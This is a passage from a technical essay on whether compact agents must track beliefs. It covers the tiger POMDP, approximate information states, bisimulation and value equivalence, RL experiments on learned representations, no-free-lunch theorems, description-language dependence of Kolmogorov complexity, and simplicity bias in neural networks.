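There are 2ᵏ possible arrangements of the tigers, so the joint belief has 2ᵏ − 1 free numbers, or 1,023 with ten rooms. Because the rooms are independent, the probability of any arrangement is a product of ten probabilities, one for each room, and ten numbers determine the entire joint belief. To act well, the agent needs only one of these, b₁, the probability that the tiger in room 1 is on the left. This number determines the expected reward of each action. It also determines how probable each possible next noise from room 1 is, and therefore how b₁ will change.

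Dropping the other nine rooms saves a lot of memory but not much program length. If all the rooms have the same accuracy, a filter for ten rooms needs only a short loop more than a filter for one. If each room has its own accuracy, each extra room might add eight bits. Either way, preferences for short programs and for small memories both favour the agent that ignores the other rooms.

The agent needs a larger summary if it may face other goals. Suppose it learns which bet it can make only after it finishes listening. Each bet is on whether the number of tigers on the left is even in a particular group of rooms, and there are 1,023 possible groups. With one room, the bet is on which side the tiger is on, and with two, it is on whether both tigers are on the same side. The table shows how many numbers the agent needs to predict its expected reward. The right-hand column does not assume independence,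 so any joint belief is possible.

| Possible bets | Independent rooms | Linked rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 1; room 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Room 1; room 2; whether both tigers are on the same side | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the ten rooms | 10 | 10 |
| Every group of rooms | 10 | 1,023 |

The last row in both columns amounts to the full joint belief. With independent rooms, the agent reaches that belief after ten bets, and further bets add no more numbers. With linked rooms, each new bet adds one number until the agent needs all 1,023. Wentworth's theorem about the least informative summary describes the end of this process, when the goals are rich enough that every difference between beliefs matters.

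While evidence is still arriving, links between rooms can also give the agent a reason to track a room that doesn't affect its reward. Suppose only room 1 matters, b₁ is 0.5, and the agent will get a reliable report on whether the tigers in rooms 1 and 2 are on the same side. If the report is "same side" and the probability of "left" in room 2 is 0.97, b₁ rises to 0.97. If that probability is 0.5, b₁ stays at 0.5. So the agent has to remember the probability for room 2 to update b₁ correctly.

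### What leaving something out can cost

In practice, a feature may affect the reward slightly, and an agent may predict its summary imperfectly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore define an approximate information state, which comes with a model of the rewards and of the summary's next value. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward, and let δ be the largest distance between the true and modelled probabilities of the next summary. An agent that plans with this model loses at most

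2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The number ρ converts errors in probability into errors in value. If δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event, ρ is the gap between the highest and lowest values in the approximate model. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors over all future steps. The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overrate the action it takes and underrate the one it should have taken.

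Suppose each of the nine other tigers in the ten-room building raises or lowers the reward by 0.001, depending on which side it is on. An agent that ignores them has an ε of at most 0.009 and a δ of zero. With γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.18 in total discounted reward, while a single prize is worth 10. A selection process that penalizes memory even slightly will favor agents that don't track those nine tigers.

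Errors in self-prediction can reduce total reward much more. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and ε and δ are both 0.01, the bound on the loss is 2, and the highest possible total is 10. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible total is 100. These are worst cases, and an agent may lose far less.

Rounded beliefs are one kind of approximate information state, but the bound covers any summary with small errors, including summaries not derived from beliefs. Sinha and Mahajan point out that one can therefore learn a summary from data by training a network to reduce ε and δ directly.

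### Bisimulation and value equivalence

Reinforcement learning researchers often describe the same kind of compression as grouping. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines a bisimulation as a way of sorting states into groups so that, for every action, any two states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. Histories can be grouped in the same way, and the group's label is then an information state. Putting every history in its own group satisfies the definition trivially, so the useful bisimulation is the coarsest one. Unlike a belief, it merges histories that differ only in what they reveal about irrelevant features, such as the tiger in room 7.

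A bisimulation metric replaces the groups with distances. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) credits Ferns and colleagues with the first such metrics that take account of reward. In a common form, the distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γW(x, y, a) ].

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where d measures the distance between states. States at distance zero are bisimilar, and the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

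Bisimulation still keeps more information than a policy needs. In the tiger problem with one decision left, the agent should listen at both belief 0.5 and belief 0.85, yet the two are 38.5 apart because opening the right-hand door is worth −45 at the first and −6.5 at the second. A bisimulation has to predict rewards even for actions that a good agent would never take. The minimal memory in Nayebi's theorem can be coarser because it keeps only the right answers to confident bets. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) makes the grouping of histories depend on the agent's own limits, namely the size of its memory and how many steps it has.

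Value equivalence applies to a model of the environment instead of a memory. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm 2020) defines a model as value equivalent to the environment if both produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and functions. A Bellman update takes a function v that gives each state a number, and computes the expected reward under a policy plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of v at the next state.

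Such a model can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose v assigns 0, 5 and 10 to the states x, y and z. The environment always moves to y, while the model gives x and z a probability of 1/2 each. The expected value of v is 5 under both, so if their rewards also match, the model is value equivalent for this v. A filter that used the model would rule out the state the world is in. Adding a second function that is 1 at y and 0 elsewhere exposes the error. With n states, n − 1 suitably different functions are enough to fix all the probabilities. A wider range of functions therefore forces the model closer to the true probabilities, just as a wider range of bets forces the summary closer to the full belief.

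Grimm argues that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that uses a learned model to plan its moves in board and video games.

### What trained agents keep

An early method makes an agent pay for information. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge a policy for each bit it takes from its observations and refund the bits it could have predicted. If z′ is the agent's next internal representation and s′ the next state, the agent's reward becomes

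r + λ[log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)].

The encoder φ produces the representation from the state, the model m predicts it from the previous representation and action, and λ is the penalty per bit. The penalty applies only to the information that the observation adds to the agent's prediction. With 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot achieved a return of 3,562. A recurrent network under a similar limit achieved 1,978, and methods that compress each observation separately achieved about 530. On another simulated robot, a policy limited to 0.3 bits used only two of the 50 coordinates in its representation.

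This result gives the belief thesis some support, because penalising the use of information produced an agent that predicts. However, Eysenbach and colleagues describe the representation as a compact code for a sequence of actions, which is not obviously a belief about the world. The agents also changed their behaviour to need less information. In a driving simulation, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and stayed further behind the car in front, so they didn't have to know its exact position. The agents could also see the full state, so the experiments tested which observations an agent can ignore more than how it combines noisy evidence.

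Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) compare three kinds of summary in *Bridging State and History Representations*. An observation-predictive summary, such as a belief, predicts reward and the next observation. A self-predictive summary is an information state. The coarsest kind determines only the optimal value of each action. If γ is 0.9, it could merge a history that leads to a prize of 9 now with one that leads to a prize of 10 a step later. They prove that every observation-predictive summary that can update itself step by step is also self-predictive, and that every self-predictive summary determines the optimal values. The reverse does not hold in either case.

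They then trained agents that differed only in what their networks had to predict. When they added 16 to 256 random numbers to the inputs of simulated robots, performance fell much faster with observation prediction than with self-prediction. Agents that learned only values did worse than both, which surprised Ni and colleagues because those agents didn't need to predict the random numbers. On 20 small grid worlds with clean observations and rare rewards, observation prediction did best, followed by self-prediction and then values alone. So the coarsest adequate summary is not always the easiest to learn. When rewards are rare, an agent gets few clues about what is relevant, and predicting everything gives it more to learn from.

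Training a network only on self-prediction can also discard information that the agent needs to earn reward. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained networks on small images in which one patch showed a random bit, redrawn at each step like a coin toss. The agent earned a reward by matching the bit. A simple decoder could recover the bit from a self-predictive network only 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, and increasing the network's representation from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised this only to 56%. When the network also had to predict reward, the decoder was right every time, and the network still left out irrelevant features. When only 2% of the steps were labelled with their rewards, the decoder was right 77% of the time.

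*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether limited capacity removes irrelevant information. Its agent learns a summary of the history that predicts reward and the next summary. During training, a second network predicts the next summary from the full history. If it does better than the agent's model, either the model is inaccurate or the summary has lost something relevant. Freed and colleagues point out that a summary that preserved the whole history would also meet this standard. The pressure to discard information comes from a separate limit on capacity, which the agent imposes by adding fixed noise to a fixed-length representation.

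In tests with moving video backgrounds, changing colours and a shifting camera, this agent scored 701 on average. A version with the same architecture that had to reconstruct the images scored 417, so limited capacity alone doesn't determine what an agent keeps. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, Freed and colleagues compared each image with the images whose summaries were most similar to its own. Only 8% of these had the same background, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, an agent that learns by reconstructing images. If the summaries ignored the background entirely, the figure would be about 1%. The two agents did about equally well on the task, although DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters.

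These experiments limited information or the size of a representation, not program length. The researchers also chose the training objectives, so the results don't show that selection for reward and compactness alone would produce self-predictive summaries.

### Beliefs about something coarser

A defender of the belief thesis can accept much of this. In the building with ten rooms, b₁ is a posterior probability that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and acts on, so the agent computes a belief in all four senses if the hidden state in question is the position of one tiger. An agent can have beliefs about some things and not others. The defender could revise the fourth premise and claim that nothing shorter than a filter for the relevant features performs as well, but the objection from counters and other small controllers would still apply.

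The revision works only if the relevant features can be separated from the rest. Suppose there are three hidden states, and an action gives a reward of 0, 5 or 10 depending on which is the true one. The alternative always gives 4. If no more evidence will arrive and only one decision remains, the agent needs only the action's expected reward. This is 5 if the agent is certain of the middle state, and also if it considers the other two equally likely, so one can't tell from this average which states the agent considers possible. No belief about a coarser feature of the world could replace the average. To treat the two cases alike, the feature would have to group all three states together, and it would then fail to distinguish the state with a reward of 0 from the one with a reward of 10.

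Such a summary has to be more like a belief when more evidence is still to come. If another observation might rule out one of the extreme states, an agent that gives the two extreme states even odds could soon expect a reward close to 0 or 10, while an agent certain of the middle state will still expect 5. Self-prediction then requires different summaries for the two cases. How much a compact agent's memory resembles a belief therefore depends partly on how much the agent still has to learn before it acts.

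Every information state determines the expected values or probabilities of the agent's own future rewards and summaries, so one could call it a belief about them. By that standard, as with the doorstop, even a memory that never changes can count as a belief, in any world where nothing affects the reward. The definition also requires only that the summary determine the probabilities, not that the agent calculate them. The agent built by Freed and colleagues does calculate them, because it plans with a learned model, but the tiger counter never does. An agent that plans with a value-equivalent model can still choose well when the probabilities it calculates are wrong about the world at every level of detail.

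Even where the compact summary is clearly a belief, the reward determines what the belief is about. Freed and colleagues note that their agent must relearn its summary when the reward changes, because it may have discarded information the new task requires. An agent that has played only for the prize in room 1 may have heard a hundred noises from room 2 and still have kept no information about where that room's tiger is.

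## The choice of description language and the no-free-lunch theorems

Premise 2, that selection favours shorter policies, does not specify the language in which length is measured, and the choice of language can change which policy is shorter. In Python, the five-state tiger controller takes about 370 bits and the model with a general solver about 2,300. In a language with a built-in command for solving POMDPs, the model takes about 230 bits and becomes the shorter program. If the language also has a single command for running controllers, the controller takes about 60 bits and is shorter again.

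The premise also gives no reason to expect a short policy to do well after histories that selection never tested. The no-free-lunch theorems concern this second problem.

### The invariance theorem

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that the choice of language hardly matters. A machine U is universal if, for every machine V, there is a string v such that U(vx) = V(x) for every program x, as *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) defines it. The string v is an interpreter that lets U run programs written for V. Putting v in front of the shortest V-program for a policy f gives a U-program for f, so

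K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + |v|.

If V is also universal, it has an interpreter u for U, so K_V(f) ≤ K_U(f) + |u|. This is the invariance theorem. The constants |u| and |v| are the same for every policy.

The theorem is useful for long tasks. The optimal tiger policy for n steps needs only a few more bits as n grows, while the complexity of a typical n-step policy grows exponentially, so the optimal policy is eventually simpler in every language. But the theorem guarantees that two particular policies keep their order in another language only if their complexities differ by more than |u| + |v|. A POMDP solver written in Python takes about 2,100 bits, already more than the 1,930-bit difference between the two tiger programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) states more generally that the difference between a given sequence's complexities on two machines can be "literally anything".

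The theorem also compares only lengths. The shortest program for a policy may be a filter on one machine and a table on another.

### A machine built for one table

We can easily build a universal machine on which a chosen history table is the shortest policy. We take any universal machine U and wire the table into a new machine, V. If a program for V begins with 0, V looks up the current history in the table and takes the action listed there. If the program begins with 1, V runs the rest of it on U.

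The chosen table now has a one-bit program. Every other policy needs exactly one bit more than on U, so the two machines rank those policies in the same order. The invariance theorem still holds, but U's interpreter for V has to contain the table. A twenty-step table with no pattern takes about 1.66 million bits. A chess computer with a stored book of openings is roughly this kind of machine, since "use the book" is a very short instruction for it.

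*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or less. The same is true of policies. A description language can therefore give short descriptions to a few tables that its designer already knows, but not to tables in general.

Requiring U and V to have short interpreters for each other excludes V if its table has no pattern, but not if the table holds the optimal tiger policy. In that case U can generate the table from the model and solver, so both interpreters can be short even though V still looks up its actions in the table.

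### Bad priors for a perfect Bayesian

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the choice of description language can matter even more for an agent that does have beliefs. They study AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight that halves with each extra bit in the environment's shortest description. It then updates these weights by Bayes' rule and chooses actions that maximise expected reward. The prior measures the simplicity of environments rather than of the agent's policy, but this simplicity depends on a universal machine in the same way.

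For pure prediction of a computable sequence, a bad choice of machine adds only a bounded number of mistakes, because the total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts, because it may never try the action that would correct its error.

Their "dogmatic prior" can hold AIXI to almost any computable policy. Take "always listen" in the tiger problem, with the rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that listening earns 0.9 per step. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent listens, but pays 0 for ever once it does anything else. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. While the agent listens, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift the balance between them. Opening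 a door is therefore worth at most

ε / (1 + ε),

which is less than 0.01 if ε is 0.01. An agent that expects about 0.9 from listening will listen for ever, with every belief correctly updated.

The machine behind this prior doesn't have to be very strange, since it can run programs for the ordinary machine with a seven-bit interpreter. An interpreter that lets the ordinary machine run this machine's programs has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and the policy "always listen" takes very few bits. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. If we instead require short interpreters relative to some reference machine, we still have to choose that machine.

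If an agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. Any finite history table therefore behaves exactly like a perfect Bayesian with some universal prior. A program can also store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and then do anything. If k is large enough, the program earns nearly as much reward as AIXI on average over all computable environments, because later rewards are heavily discounted. So high average reward over all computable environments doesn't rule out a table.

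### Averaging over every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, raise the more basic question of why any learner should do better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible sequences of breakfasts and 128 possible learning rules. There are 128 rules because each rule makes a guess for each of seven possible pasts, including the empty one. The table shows how many times three of these rules guess wrong. All three guess T on the first day.

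| Actual sequence | Repeat yesterday | Opposite of yesterday | Always T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the same is true of the other 125 rules. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

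A Bayesian who starts with this uniform distribution learns by ruling out sequences. After two tasty breakfasts, only TTT and TTN remain possible. But they are equally probable, so the chance of a tasty third breakfast is still 1/2, and in general updating doesn't make guesses about unobserved breakfasts any more or less accurate.

The same holds for an agent whose actions affect what happens. Suppose the reward and observation that follow each possible history and action are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The agent's history then gives it no information about the results of any action. Averaged over all such worlds, every policy has the same expected reward, and the shortest policy repeats a single action. The first premise fails on this average, because making actions depend on the history does not increase expected reward.

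The result depends heavily on which possibilities are treated as equally probable. If each breakfast is instead decided by tossing a coin with an unknown bias, and all biases are equally probable, the chance of T after two T's is 3/4. Either prior could be called neutral, but only the second allows learning. The theorem also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that a learner is a fixed rule from data to guesses, with no other input.

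A weaker version needs no distribution at all. For every such learner, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. (The sequence in Legg's proof is an example.)

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same counting argument applies to the claim that experience has taught us which learners work. In its example, creatures are born with a fixed response to each of 19 possible inputs, and each response is one of 19 values. A creature survives a day only if it responds correctly to that day's input. If the initial population contains all possible response functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days are split evenly among the 19 responses to any new input. If the fourth day brings a new input, only one in 19 of them survives, the same fraction as without selection. Selection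 can produce general competence only if the initial population already favours some functions over others.

### Replies to the no-free-lunch theorems

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, replace the uniform distribution with Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more weight to data that short programs can generate. Under this prior, some algorithm that sees the yes-or-no labels of all but a fixed number of items will guess the rest better than chance on average, provided there are enough items.

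Lattimore and Hutter themselves call the result "extremely weak". In their proof, a preference for simple rules gives an advantage only when every visible label is the same. The rule "all labels are the same" then keeps a prior weight above some fixed level however many items there are, while the weight of each exception shrinks towards zero. They also show that this preference can fail badly on unrepresentative data. If the correct label of a four-digit binary string is its first digit, and the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings.

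The universal prior also depends on the machine. We can modify an ordinary universal machine so that it reads a million extra bits at the start of its program and, wherever one of these bits is 1, flips the corresponding bit of its output. The modified machine is still universal, since a million zeros leave the output unchanged. But if its programs are random, the first million bits of output are random too, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies in full to those bits. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, universal priors can have any distribution over sequences of a given length.

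Using the universal prior to answer someone who doubts that the world is learnable is circular, because it assumes that regular worlds are more probable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this assumption by calling a uniform prior absurd for any real situation. That is surely right, but we know it from experience, and the doubter has asked us to justify relying on that kind of evidence.

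Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead point out that assuming a uniform distribution over sequences amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert has to justify this assumption. Critics who propose another distribution take on a burden of proof that should have been his.

They also argue that most learning algorithms take a model as input along with the data, rather than being fixed rules from data to guesses. The model states what the user assumes about the problem, and the algorithm's guarantees are relative to it. A Bayesian with the right prior has the best expected performance according to that prior, and under weak conditions the posterior concentrates on the truth if the truth is in the model. These guarantees are conditional on the model, so they don't beg the question. This view also suits belief filters very well, since the theorem that beliefs suffice for optimal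 action already assumes a known POMDP. But it gives no general reason to prefer simple models. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accordingly finds no absolute justification for any choice of model, simple or not.

Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue from real data that incompressible sequences are very rare in practice, even though almost all sequences of a given length are incompressible. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, and neural networks have biases that suit it. This reasoning would be circular as a justification of induction, because it extrapolates from problems already seen. But the argument from compactness to belief is an empirical claim about what selection produces, so it can rely on ordinary evidence, as any other science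 does.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the data. They give the universal machine access to all the information a learner already has, including known languages, software and records. Another predictor can then outperform the resulting universal predictor by at most the amount of further information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. This argument isn't circular either, but it guarantees good predictions only if some accessible predictor makes them.

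Their proposal replaces simplicity with accessibility, which changes what the belief argument can show. A filter takes one short command if a POMDP solver is in the software library, but so does a history table if a finished one is on the disk. The shortest policy therefore depends on what is already available to the selecting process. Their guarantee also covers prediction with unlimited computing time, so it doesn't remove the problem Leike and Hutter found for agents that act.

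### Dividing a policy into beliefs and a decision rule

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a preference for short descriptions does not settle how an agent's policy divides into reasoning and goals, even if everyone agrees on a language and we know the policy completely. They describe a person as a planner p, which may be biased or irrational, combined with a reward function R, so that p(R) is the person's policy. The task is to recover p and R from the policy.

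Some of the shortest ways to split a person's policy into a planner and a reward function are useless. In one, the planner ignores the reward function and simply carries out the policy, so the person wants nothing. In another, the planner is perfectly greedy and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person never makes a mistake. A third reverses both the planner and the reward of the second, so the person always does the worst thing possible. A short program can build each of these pairs from the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives back the policy. All three are therefore within a constant of the shortest possible length. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the pair we would consider correct also gives a pair of about the same length.

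Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which these conversions are short. They admit that a rigged language could give the correct pair a one-symbol name. They also argue, less formally, that the correct pair is much longer than the minimum because its description has to include the details of human biases. Penalizing running time doesn't help single out the correct pair, since the degenerate pairs run about as fast as the policy.

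Much of this also applies to beliefs. Let f map a history h to a supposed belief and let d be the decision rule, so that the policy is d(f(h)). For any policy, f can return the whole history and d can compute the action from it. Alternatively, f can compute the action and return a belief that specifies it with complete certainty, such as "this is a situation for listening", and d can convert that belief into the action. Both divisions have description lengths within a constant of the shortest possible, by the same argument as before.

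Reversing both an agent's belief and its desire can also leave its behavior unchanged. An agent that thinks the tiger is on the left and wants to avoid it opens the right-hand door, and so does an agent that thinks the tiger is on the right and wants to meet it. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example in which Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want Bob's money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his cards are better.

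The result carries over only in part, because a belief, unlike a goal, can be checked against the world. If the POMDP is given, the correct posterior after each history can be calculated, so only one f is right and its reversed twin is wrong. If the policy also depends on the history only through the belief, d is fixed for every reachable belief. But none of this depends on simplicity. The correct f has to include the probabilities in T and O, which for the tiger problem are twelve numbers, or about 96 bits. The policy doesn't determine these probabilities, since noises with an accuracy of 7/8 would lead to the same counting rule. A preference for the shortest division would therefore tend to choose a degenerate one over the correct one.

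One can look inside the agent instead. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that Alice's motives would be plain from her code if one version of it estimated her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest.

### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, rejects the preference for short descriptions altogether. Bennett recommends the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one compatible with the most possible statements about the world, on the principle that explanations should be no more specific than necessary.

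The weakest hypothesis, meaning the one compatible with the most statements, is not always the shortest. In Bennett's example there are six complete statements, each a set of symbols, and two hypotheses fit the known cases. The shortest is "z", which has one symbol and is compatible with two of the statements, while the weakest is "j and k", which has two symbols and is compatible with four.

Bennett also compared the two criteria on four-bit binary arithmetic, where each problem has 16 possible inputs. After 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis gave the complete rule in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. For multiplication, the figures were 46% and 21%. With six examples of addition, the two were almost equal, at 11% and 10%.

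Bennett's theorem, that weakness maximises the probability of generalising if all tasks are equally likely, is less convincing than the experiments. By definition, a hypothesis generalises to a task if it permits all the correct decisions and no others. The proof counts as a success every set of decisions that a hypothesis permits, and so ignores the wrong decisions that a weak hypothesis also permits. Suppose the task in the example grows to cover all six statements. The hypothesis "z" is right if exactly its two statements are correct, and "j and k" is right if exactly its four are. Each succeeds in one case, so if all cases are equally likely, neither has an advantage. Under a uniform distribution, the no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to weakness as much as to shortness.

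Weakness would give belief filters little support in any case. A partial history table that lists an action for each history seen so far, and permits anything after all the others, is weaker than any filter whose rule fixes an action after every history. The table counts as a candidate only if the language can express "otherwise, do anything".

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) accepts that simplicity and generalisation often go together, but attributes this to the vocabulary used to describe policies. If a vocabulary had a symbol for every possible fact, every policy could be written as a single symbol, and all policies would be equally simple. Real systems have room for only finitely many symbols, and Bennett argues that designers and natural selection favour vocabularies in which versatile, weakly constrained policies are short. On this view, short policies do well because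 designers or natural selection have already fitted the vocabulary to the tasks.

### What a language-independent argument would need

*Realism about the external world* (2026) builds a theory on algorithmic probability and counts a claim as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By this standard, nobody can show that a filter is the shortest policy for a single problem, because there is always a universal machine that encodes a rival policy in one bit.

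A claim about an infinite family of problems can meet the standard only if it shows that, as the horizon or the number of environments grows, every rival becomes longer than the filter by more than any fixed number of bits. Tables written out entry by entry become that much longer, because a machine can have only finitely many of them built in. The recorder and the table-builder don't, because they stay longer than a filter by a nearly constant number of bits, and for any such gap some language reverses the order. Program length alone therefore can't single out the filter in every language, however large the problems become.

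Counting memory states avoids the problem of choosing a description language, because the number of distinct states doesn't depend on how they are encoded. The theorems of Wentworth and Nayebi therefore hold in every description language, but they don't determine how the agent updates its memory.

The alternative is to give up independence from the description language and specify one, namely the language of the process that produces the agent. Researchers would have to identify this language before looking at the agents, since otherwise they could call any result simple. For a neural network, this means finding out which functions its architecture and training make easy to reach.

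## Simplicity bias in neural networks

Most AI agents are trained neural networks, so for them Premise 2 claims that training finds short policies. Besides program length, researchers use at least two measures of shortness in networks. Parameter norm is the overall size of the network's weights, usually the sum of their squares. Parameter volume is the share of all possible weight settings that produce the same behaviour. These three measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

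### Random weights tend to give simple functions

Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute one function, and many settings give the same function. Take a single unit with two binary inputs that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. Only two of the 16 functions of two binary inputs are constant, but with w₁, w₂ and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the unit computes a constant function about 55% of the time. It computes "x₁ or x₂" 4.2% of the time and "x₁ and x₂" 1.5% of the time, although the two have equally short programs. No setting of the weights makes it compute "exactly one of the two". In this example, simple functions take up more of the parameter space, but the architecture determines which functions count as simple.

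Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this bias on functions of seven binary inputs. Each function's outputs form a 128-bit string, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They used a Lempel-Ziv measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It roughly counts the new substrings that appear as the string is read from left to right, so it detects repetition but not every regularity. For example, a long stretch of the binary digits of π would count as complex, although a short program can print it.

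In one experiment, researchers drew 100 million random weight settings for a fully connected network with ten layers of 40 units. When the weights had a small spread, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so all levels of complexity were about equally likely. When the spread was eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But complex functions outnumber simple ones by even more, so most draws produced complex functions.

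Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. A function picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training data perfectly does no better than chance on the test. Networks with the stronger simplicity bias predicted simple targets much better than networks with the weaker bias, but both did badly on complex targets. The functions found by training were close to the complexity predicted by applying Bayes' rule to the random draws, so volume explains much of the outcome of training in these networks. Fully connected networks showed a similar pattern on two standard image datasets.

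A function of seven bits could describe a tiger agent's decision after seven noises, so this is some evidence for premise 2. But the network receives all seven bits at once and carries nothing from one step to the next. A function's probability is also the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, by whatever method, so it can't show whether training favours a belief filter over another way of computing the same policy.

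### Program length and norm in looped networks

A memory state needs a different architecture. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and passes its activations on to the next. A transformer, the architecture used in large language models, combines information across positions in a sequence through a fixed number of layers. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work arguing for a simplicity bias in transformers on Boolean functions, but that work also concerns functions of a fixed input.

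Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can extend their working memory. Their weights have a fixed precision δ, so the smallest non-zero weight has size δ. Musat proves that as K(f) grows, the ratio between the two sides of

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

approaches 1. Here θ stands for the weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay, a standard training technique, keeps small.

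Musat's proof turns a network into a program by listing the network's N non-zero weights, using about log₂ N bits to give the position of each. It turns a program into a network by encoding the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty matrix, and adding a fixed circuit that reads and runs the program. The number of weights this takes approaches the proof's asymptotic formula slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, but the matrix in the proof would need about 375,000.

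This is the closest thing to a proof of premise 2 for networks with memory, but it covers only the network with the smallest possible norm and doesn't address whether training finds that network. The theorem also doesn't extend to volume. Suppose all the weights are drawn independently from one distribution and the network grows ever wider. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a useful bias towards short programs.

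### Exact counters and what training finds instead

Experiments on counting test premise 2 more directly. In the simplest task, a network reads strings of a's followed by the same number of b's and predicts each next symbol. It has to count to predict when the string will end.

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) selected recurrent networks for the lowest two-part description length, which is the length of the network's description plus the length of the data encoded using the network. They searched with a genetic algorithm that randomly changed the networks' units, connections and weights. For strings of a's followed by equally many b's, it found a network with one hidden unit, which adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. The training strings had at most 22 a's, but the network was small enough for Lan and colleagues to prove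 that it works for any number. None of the 84 standard network configurations they trained for comparison was perfect.

The search also merged histories where the task allowed it. In another task, the number of c's at the end equals the total number of a's and b's. The network the search found keeps only this total, not separate counts of a's and b's, so its counter has the same value after "aab" as after "abb".

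The search failed on strings with two kinds of nested brackets, which require a network to keep track of which kind it opened last. Lan and colleagues had built an exact solution by hand, and its total length was 693 bits shorter than that of the best network the search found. The exact solution therefore scored better on the objective, but the algorithm didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues had the same difficulty with transformers and gradient-based training.

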